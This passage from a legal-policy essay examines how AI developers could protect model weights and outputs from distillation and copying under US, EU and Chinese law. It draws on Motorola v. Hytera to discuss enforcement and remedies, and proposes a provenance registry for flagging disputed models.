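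No AI developer appears to have sued a rival over distillation. Gatto and Walter report that OpenAI cut off DeepSeek's access and threatened legal action, but didn't sue. They suggest that OpenAI may have held back because it would be hard to sue a company in China, prove what it took and enforce a judgment. The US government has publicly accused six Chinese companies, but none is known to have been prosecuted for distillation.

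### When breaking the terms becomes breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue if they meet certain conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The information doesn't have to be secret or protected by copyright, so a claim under the Act avoids the main weakness in Alder's other claims.

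In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had broken his department's rules, but his job gave him access to the database. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. A customer who trains a rival model on Alder's answers has similarly misused information it was allowed to see.

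The legal position changes once Alder has shut Birch out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that the company had violated the Act. The court also said that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the Act.

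Sokhansanj relies on a more recent case, *United States v. Cuomo*. The defendants entered other people's credentials on a state website open to the public to get past its identity check and extract protected records. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions. The comparison with distillation isn't exact, because those records were meant only for particular people, whereas a distiller gets answers available to any paying customer.

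The table applies these cases to Birch. The predictions are uncertain, since no court has applied the Act to distillation.

| What Birch does | Violation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own account to train a rival model | Probably not | Alder had let it in, and a forbidden purpose isn't enough |
| Opens an account under an invented name before any ban | Doubtful | Birch lied, but it got past a check that was open to any customer |
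| Returns under false names after Alder bans it | Probably | Alder had withdrawn permission, and Birch evaded the ban |
| Signs in with a stranger's credentials | Probably | Birch used someone else's permission, as in *Cuomo* |
| Buys saved answers from a broker | Probably not, unless it helped arrange the access | Birch never used Alder's computers |

Alder can easily strengthen its position by sending Birch a written notice that names the company and withdraws all access for it and anyone acting on its behalf. Alder would then have to link the later accounts to Birch. Closing one anonymous account is weaker evidence, because Birch could say it didn't know the ban applied to the whole company.

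Gatto and Walter also mention the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. The Act is therefore little use for protecting answers that have no copyright.

### The EU's rules on trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as US law does, and would likewise cover an employee who copied a closed model's weights. It expressly allows people to observe, study and test a publicly available product. Its preamble says that a contract can restrict reverse engineering, so a ban on distillation may have more force than the contractual ban in *Aqua Connect* did.

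The directive also forbids acquiring a secret by conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". A European court could apply that phrase to the use of false accounts, but the developer would still have to show that the model's answers revealed a secret.

One provision lets trade secret owners act against people who sell or import goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if they knew or should have known about the theft. This might apply to companies that sell a model built with stolen secrets, but it is unclear whether a model that people download or use online counts as "goods".

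German unfair competition law can forbid a company from imitating a competitor's product if it obtained the necessary knowledge dishonestly, which might cover extraction through fake accounts. English law has no general claim for unfair competition, so a developer there would rely mainly on claims for breach of confidence and breach of contract.

### Beijing's ruling on copied parameters

A Chinese court has gone further than any US court in protecting the weights themselves. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against Yiruike, which operates the camera app B612. Douyin had trained a model for a camera filter that turns people into comic-book characters, and Yiruike then released a similar filter.

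Douyin showed that the two models had nearly identical structures and parameters. Yiruike then couldn't show that it had developed its own model independently, and the lack of a convincing explanation counted against it.

The court relied on a general clause in China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law that requires businesses to act honestly and follow commercial ethics. It reasoned that Douyin had invested in the model and gained a competitive advantage from it, and that Yiruike had taken this advantage without doing the work. The court awarded about 1.6 million yuan (roughly $220,000).

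Douyin could win on this basis without proving copyright or secrecy, so a developer of open weights might try the same argument against a Chinese company that ignored its licence. The company would reply that the developer had invited everyone to use the file. The ruling helps less against distillation, which doesn't copy parameters. Chinese courts also aren't generally bound by earlier judgments in the way US courts are.

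Another part of the law may fit distillation better. Since October 2025, it has barred businesses from using fraud or evading technical controls to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds, if this harms the competitor and disrupts competition. Anthropic could argue that this covers answers collected through fake accounts. A Chinese court would have to decide whether answers that Claude writes on request are data that Anthropic "holds", and whether Anthropic has suffered any harm in China, where it doesn't sell Claude.

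### Evidence, and the risks of registration

Each claim requires different records, and a developer needs to start keeping most of them before any dispute.

| Claim | What the developer should be able to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret: copied weight file | Limited access, confidentiality agreements, download logs, and a match with the suspect's file | Finding the copy if the thief uses it privately |
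| Trade secret: collected answers | Specific information that it withheld from customers, safeguards, and logs showing deception | Ordinary answers probably aren't secret |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A clear ban or access barrier, and accounts linked to the company that got round it | Proving who controlled the accounts |
| Chinese unfair competition law: copied parameters | Its investment in the model, and closely matching structure and parameters | A student model has different parameters |

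A registry entry would help most in a claim over a stolen weight file. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* reports that courts increasingly expect plaintiffs to identify their secrets precisely. A hash identifies a weight file precisely without revealing its contents. If investigators find an unaltered copy on Birch's servers, Alder can use its dated entry to show that the copy matches the file it registered. The entry wouldn't show that Alder had guarded the file properly, and it would add little to a claim over answers collected from the model.

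Depositing a model's weights could endanger their trade secret status. Gatto and Walter warn that publishing a patent application ends secrecy for whatever it discloses, and that the public can ask to see works deposited with the Copyright Office. The Office sometimes accepts identifying material instead of a full copy. A provenance registry could likewise accept a hash instead of the weights and keep the fingerprints of closed models confidential.

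The list of parent and teacher models is harder to handle, because a developer's choice of teachers and training data may be a valuable secret. A registry could seal those details and show them only to a neutral examiner in a dispute. But customers and rivals then couldn't check them, and the registry would lose much of the openness that is supposed to deter extraction.

A public challenge to a registry entry could also affect companies that have done nothing wrong. If Alder challenges Birch's entry, alleging that Birch built its model on stolen secrets, businesses that use the model might have reason to know of the theft and could face claims if they carry on. That would help Alder if the accusation is true, but a false one could lose Birch customers before anyone has examined the evidence. The registry should therefore mark unproven challenges clearly.

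## Can a winning owner enforce the remedy?

Suppose a US court has found that Birch took Alder's trade secrets. The court can order Birch to stop using its model, pay damages and delete the weights. Birch will probably comply if it has customers or assets in the United States. If it is based in China and sells little abroad, Alder may collect nothing. If someone has already published the weights, no order will get them back. Alder's best hope then is that hosting sites, cloud companies and large buyers refuse the model.

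### Orders to stop using a model

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation". If Birch copied a weight file, an injunction could forbid the company to run the model, sell access, release the weights or train new models from them. A judge can fine a company for each day it disobeys.

Such orders often come late. The American radio maker Motorola sued its Chinese competitor Hytera in March 2017 and got its verdict in February 2020. Few AI models stay competitive for that long. Alder could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and that money couldn't repair the harm.

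*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) describes milder orders a court could make against a tainted model. A "head-start" injunction would ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. But if extraction saved Birch six months and the lawsuit took three years, a judge might decide the advantage had already expired. The court could also let Birch continue in return for a royalty.

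The judge in Motorola's case thought a worldwide sales ban would cause too much difficulty during the pandemic, so he instead ordered Hytera to pay a royalty of $80.32 for each radio. A judge might be just as reluctant to switch off a model that many businesses rely on. A royalty on a model could be a share of the revenue from selling access, but if Birch gives its weights away, there are no sales to base it on.

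Hytera then launched new radios that it described as redesigned "from the ground up". After a week-long hearing, the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the new radios substantially the same as the old ones and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties, plus interest. By the same reasoning, Birch couldn't escape an order by retraining a copied model for a few months and renaming it. Alder would find it harder to extend the order to a new model that Birch trained from random weights.

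### How much Birch would owe

The Act offers three ways to calculate damages. Alder can claim Birch's profits from the theft. It can claim its own losses plus any benefit to Birch that those losses don't already include, such as development costs Birch avoided. Or the court can set a reasonable royalty.

Motorola's case against Hytera shows how two ways of calculating an award compare. The Seventh Circuit's opinion, reprinted in Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), put Hytera's profits from trade secret theft at $135.8 million. The second calculation added Motorola's lost profits of $86.2 million to Hytera's avoided research costs of $73.6 million, for a total of $159.8 million. A thief can ask a court to reduce an award of profits by showing how much of them came from its own work, but the judges said that the second calculation allows no such reduction.

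The Act still covers only benefits "caused by the misappropriation", so Alder would have to show which costs the extraction had spared Birch. Suppose Birch spent $40 million on a model that would otherwise have cost $100 million, but part of the $60 million saving came from published research and an open-weight base model, which Birch was free to use. The Act would not cover that part. If the misappropriation was "willful and malicious", the court can add up to twice the basic award.

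| Share of the saving credited to extraction | Basic award | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $9 million |
| 30% | $18 million | $54 million |
| 70% | $42 million | $126 million |
| 100% | $60 million | $180 million |

If Birch copied Alder's weight file, the share could be close to 100%, since the file replaces almost all the work. If Birch distilled Alder's model instead, experts could defend very different figures. In the AppWorld experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, only about a third of the student model's gain depended on having a closed teacher. Birch would cite that result, and Alder would reply that a benchmark score is weak evidence of what the same progress would have cost.

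Avoided costs are also a risky basis for a claim. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an avoided-cost award of about $285 million because the owner's secrets had kept their value and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using them. In that court, an injunction against Birch could weaken Alder's claim for money. The Seventh Circuit, however, allowed Motorola to count avoided costs because Hytera had used the stolen code to build a competing product and sell it worldwide.

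### Seizing and deleting the model

In extraordinary circumstances, a US court can order officers to seize a trade secret without warning the person who has it. That could stop an employee who has just copied a weight file to a portable drive. It would do little about copies on rented servers in several countries.

Copyright law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that this power extends to articles that can be used to make them, which might include a model that isn't itself a copy. But Alder would first need a copyright that Birch had infringed.

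The best precedents for deleting a model come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures, as well as the data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. According to *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), the FTC wants to stop companies from profiting from data they collected deceptively. *Position* (2026) adds that deleting only the data would let a company keep most of what it had gained.

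These orders show that deletion is a workable remedy, but they came from settlements with a regulator, which a competitor can't demand. Alder would have to rely on the court's power under the Defend Trade Secrets Act to require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret. It would also have trouble checking that Birch had obeyed. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that stopping AI agents at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere, and Birch could likewise keep a copy of the model on another server. If Birch later released a model based on that copy, a deposited fingerprint might reveal its origin.

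Complete deletion could be excessive if Birch had only fine-tuned its own model on Alder's answers. Researchers are working on "unlearning", which tries to remove the effects of particular training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses it as a possible alternative to destroying a whole model. A simpler order would require Birch to return to the last version it saved before training on Alder's answers. Birch would lose only its later training, but the order would work only if Birch had kept that version and Alder could prove when the training on its answers began.

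### When the defendant is in China

Hytera recruited Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought more than 10,000 technical documents with them. It sold radios containing Motorola's code around the world. Motorola sued in Illinois for copyright infringement and trade secret theft. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit reached different conclusions about the foreign sales under copyright law and trade secret law.

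Motorola got no copyright damages for sales outside the United States. It kept identical copies of its code on servers in several countries and couldn't show that the engineers had downloaded it from the server in Illinois. An AI developer that stores weights in data centres around the world should therefore keep records of which server each download came from.

The trade secret act reaches further. Motorola could claim Hytera's profits on sales anywhere because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, which counted as an act in the United States in furtherance of the theft. If a court accepts that distillation takes a trade secret, sending queries to an American data centre or selling the resulting model to Americans could meet the same requirement.

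The Seventh Circuit upheld $407.4 million in trade secret damages against Hytera, two-thirds of it punitive. Hytera argued that the provision on foreign conduct applied only to crimes, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025 (*No. 24-725*, 2025). The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

Collecting the money has taken years of further litigation. By August 2023, Hytera was more than a year late with a $49 million royalty payment, and Judge Martha Pacold said she would halt its radio sales worldwide until it paid (Urgent Communications, *Judge rules Hytera parent in contempt, proposes to halt two-way-radio sales globally*). Hytera soon put $56.7 million into escrow, and she dropped the threat (Urgent Communications, *Judge purges contempt finding against Hytera, drops proposed global injunction*).

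Meanwhile, Hytera had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its new radios didn't infringe Motorola's rights. Pacold ordered Hytera to withdraw that case. Her *April 2 2024 Court Order Contempt Sanctions* (2024) found that Hytera had disobeyed, and this time she banned its radio sales worldwide (Motorola Solutions, *Hytera continues to use stolen trade secrets*). In August 2025 she held Hytera in contempt again because it had sold a subsidiary for €75.5 million while it owed Motorola $489 million and was under an order not to transfer assets (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Wins Contempt Order Over Hytera Subsidiary Sale*).

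By July 2026 Hytera had paid $232 million, or 37% of the original $631.6 million judgment, which included interest and legal fees. The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026) adds that Motorola had also received $61 million in royalties and was pursuing about $116 million more. Motorola fared much better than an owner would under the earlier deterrence calculation, which assumed a 5% chance of enforcement against a copier largely out of the courts' reach. But Hytera had American subsidiaries and sold radios in many countries, so a threat to its sales could make it pay. A Chinese developer that gives away its weights and earns its money at home has much less to lose from such a threat.

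Alder also can't count on a Chinese court to collect for it. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts can enforce a foreign judgment if the other country would do the same for theirs. A court in Wuhan first did this for an American judgment in 2017, in a dispute over a sale of shares. China's highest court issued guidance in 2022 that made recognition easier in general, but it doesn't cover intellectual property or unfair competition cases. It also lets courts refuse damages far above the actual loss, which would put most of Motorola's award in doubt.

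Alder could instead sue in China, as Douyin did, though Douyin won only about $220,000. Alder could also use arbitration, because China belongs to the New York Convention, whose members enforce foreign arbitration awards. But an arbitration clause in Alder's terms would bind only a company that had accepted them, so Alder would have to prove that Birch was behind the false accounts.

### Why import bans miss downloads

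If a foreign company won't pay, an American owner can sometimes keep that company's products out of the United States. The US International Trade Commission can order customs officers to stop imports made through unfair competition. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a Chinese company had hired workers from a factory in China that used an American company's secret process for making steel railway wheels. A federal appeals court let the commission bar the Chinese company's wheels, even though the theft had happened entirely in China.

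The same court made this power almost useless against downloads in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015). ClearCorrect's partner in Pakistan designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect used them to print dental aligners. The commission tried to bar the files, but the court ruled that it has power only over "articles", meaning physical things.

The commission could probably bar a robot or phone imported with a stolen model installed, but not the same model downloaded from a Chinese website. Congress could change that by extending the law to digital files. Customs officers couldn't inspect every download, so the commission would have to direct its orders at American hosts and sellers.

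### Weights that are already public

*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) warns that owners may lose practical control of a model once its files circulate widely. This happened to Meta in March 2023, when someone leaked the first LLaMA weights, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded the files, but people kept sharing the weights elsewhere.

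Takedown notices work because US copyright law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if the host removes material promptly after a valid notice. If weights have no copyright, a host that ignores the notice risks no copyright liability. Many hosts will comply anyway, since removing one model is easier than investigating its legal status. A developer can probably send such notices in good faith while the law remains unsettled, but anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages. A notice has a stronger legal basis when the upload includes code or documentation that the developer's staff wrote.

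Songwriters and other authors may have a stronger claim to removal than the developer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of someone's work, every new copy of the model is another infringement unless a defence applies. On that theory, an author could send notices against Alder's official release as well as Birch's copy.

US trade secret law gives owners little power over hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims about what users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. But the trade secret act states that it is not "a law pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of other statutes, so the exception probably doesn't apply. A federal court in Massachusetts read the two laws this way in 2018, in a case against the employer-review site Glassdoor. Under the EU's Digital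 Services Act, by contrast, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content of any kind and leaves it up.

Most known removals and corrections have come from publicity rather than court orders. The developers of Llama3-V apologised and took their model down in June 2024, within days of evidence emerging that they had copied another model. When Miqu-70B leaked, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, left a comment on its Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit. Both responses were quick and cheap, but the first depended on the developers caring about their reputation.

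Remedies are hard to enforce against downstream users who acted in good faith. Someone who downloads stolen weights without reason to suspect the theft hasn't misappropriated a secret. If Alder then gives them clear notice, continued use may be unlawful. In many states, however, a court can let a business that invested heavily before the notice keep using the secret if it pays a royalty. If the weights have spread widely enough, they may no longer be secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to ban the posting of a program for unlocking DVDs because it was already widely available online. Alder therefore has to act within days of a leak. Even if it acts too late, it could still claim damages from the original thief.

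If Birch built on Alder's published weights in breach of the licence, Birch's innocent customers have not broken any contract with Alder. They would be at risk only if copyright covers weights. In that case, good faith would not be a defence to infringement, though it can reduce the damages.

### Where a registry would help most

Hosts, cloud companies and buyers can refuse a model without a court order. A registry would help them by keeping a record of each model that they can check, and by listing the date and status of each complaint. The hash in a registry entry would identify exact copies on any site, and the fingerprint could reveal many altered copies.

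They need to match their response to the evidence. The scheme below is one possibility.

| Evidence against a model | Host | Cloud company | Large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar style or answers | Takes no action | Takes no action | Asks the vendor about teacher models |
| Close match between weights, not yet explained | Keeps the model up, marked as disputed | Keeps serving existing customers | Delays new purchases |
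| Exact copy of a closed model's file | Suspends downloads and hears the uploader | Suspends public access | Stops using it |
| A neutral examiner's finding of unlicensed copying | Removes it, subject to appeal | Stops selling access | Replaces it |

Procurement offices are the best place to require registration. If Hugging Face refused every unregistered model, it would have to turn away nearly everyone at first, including hobbyists who had done nothing wrong. A large company uses far fewer models and can ask about each one. DoorDash, for example, could tell the House committees how many families of Chinese models it had authorised. Cloud companies can check the models they offer to the public, as Fireworks AI did with Kimi, but they often can't see what a customer runs on a rented server.

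Automatic removal would do a lot of harm. Even if each innocent model on Hugging Face had only a 1% chance of falsely matching a registry entry, the site would wrongly flag about 20,000 of its 2 million models.

Complaints from people can be wrong too. In October 2022 the start-up Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of an image generator it had helped create. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak. Hugging Face left the model up, marked it as disputed and asked for a formal legal request. Stability soon withdrew its complaint. If Hugging Face had removed the model at once, users would have lost access to a legitimate release.

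Existing law offers two models for appealing a removal. A US uploader who disputes a copyright notice can send a counter-notice, and the host normally restores the material 10 to 14 working days later unless the complainant sues. The EU requires all but the smallest platforms to explain removals, reconsider them on request and take part in outside dispute settlement. A registry could combine the two by sending disputes to a neutral examiner, who would have a deadline of, say, 20 working days.

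Courts usually require a company seeking a preliminary injunction to deposit money in case its claim turns out to be wrong, and a registry could do the same before asking anyone to suspend a model. If suspension would cost Birch $50,000 per working day, Alder would have to deposit $1 million for a review lasting 20 working days. A small developer with a good complaint couldn't afford that. The registry could waive the deposit when the hashes match exactly, since a false match is practically impossible. Otherwise, it could leave the model available while the examiner decides.
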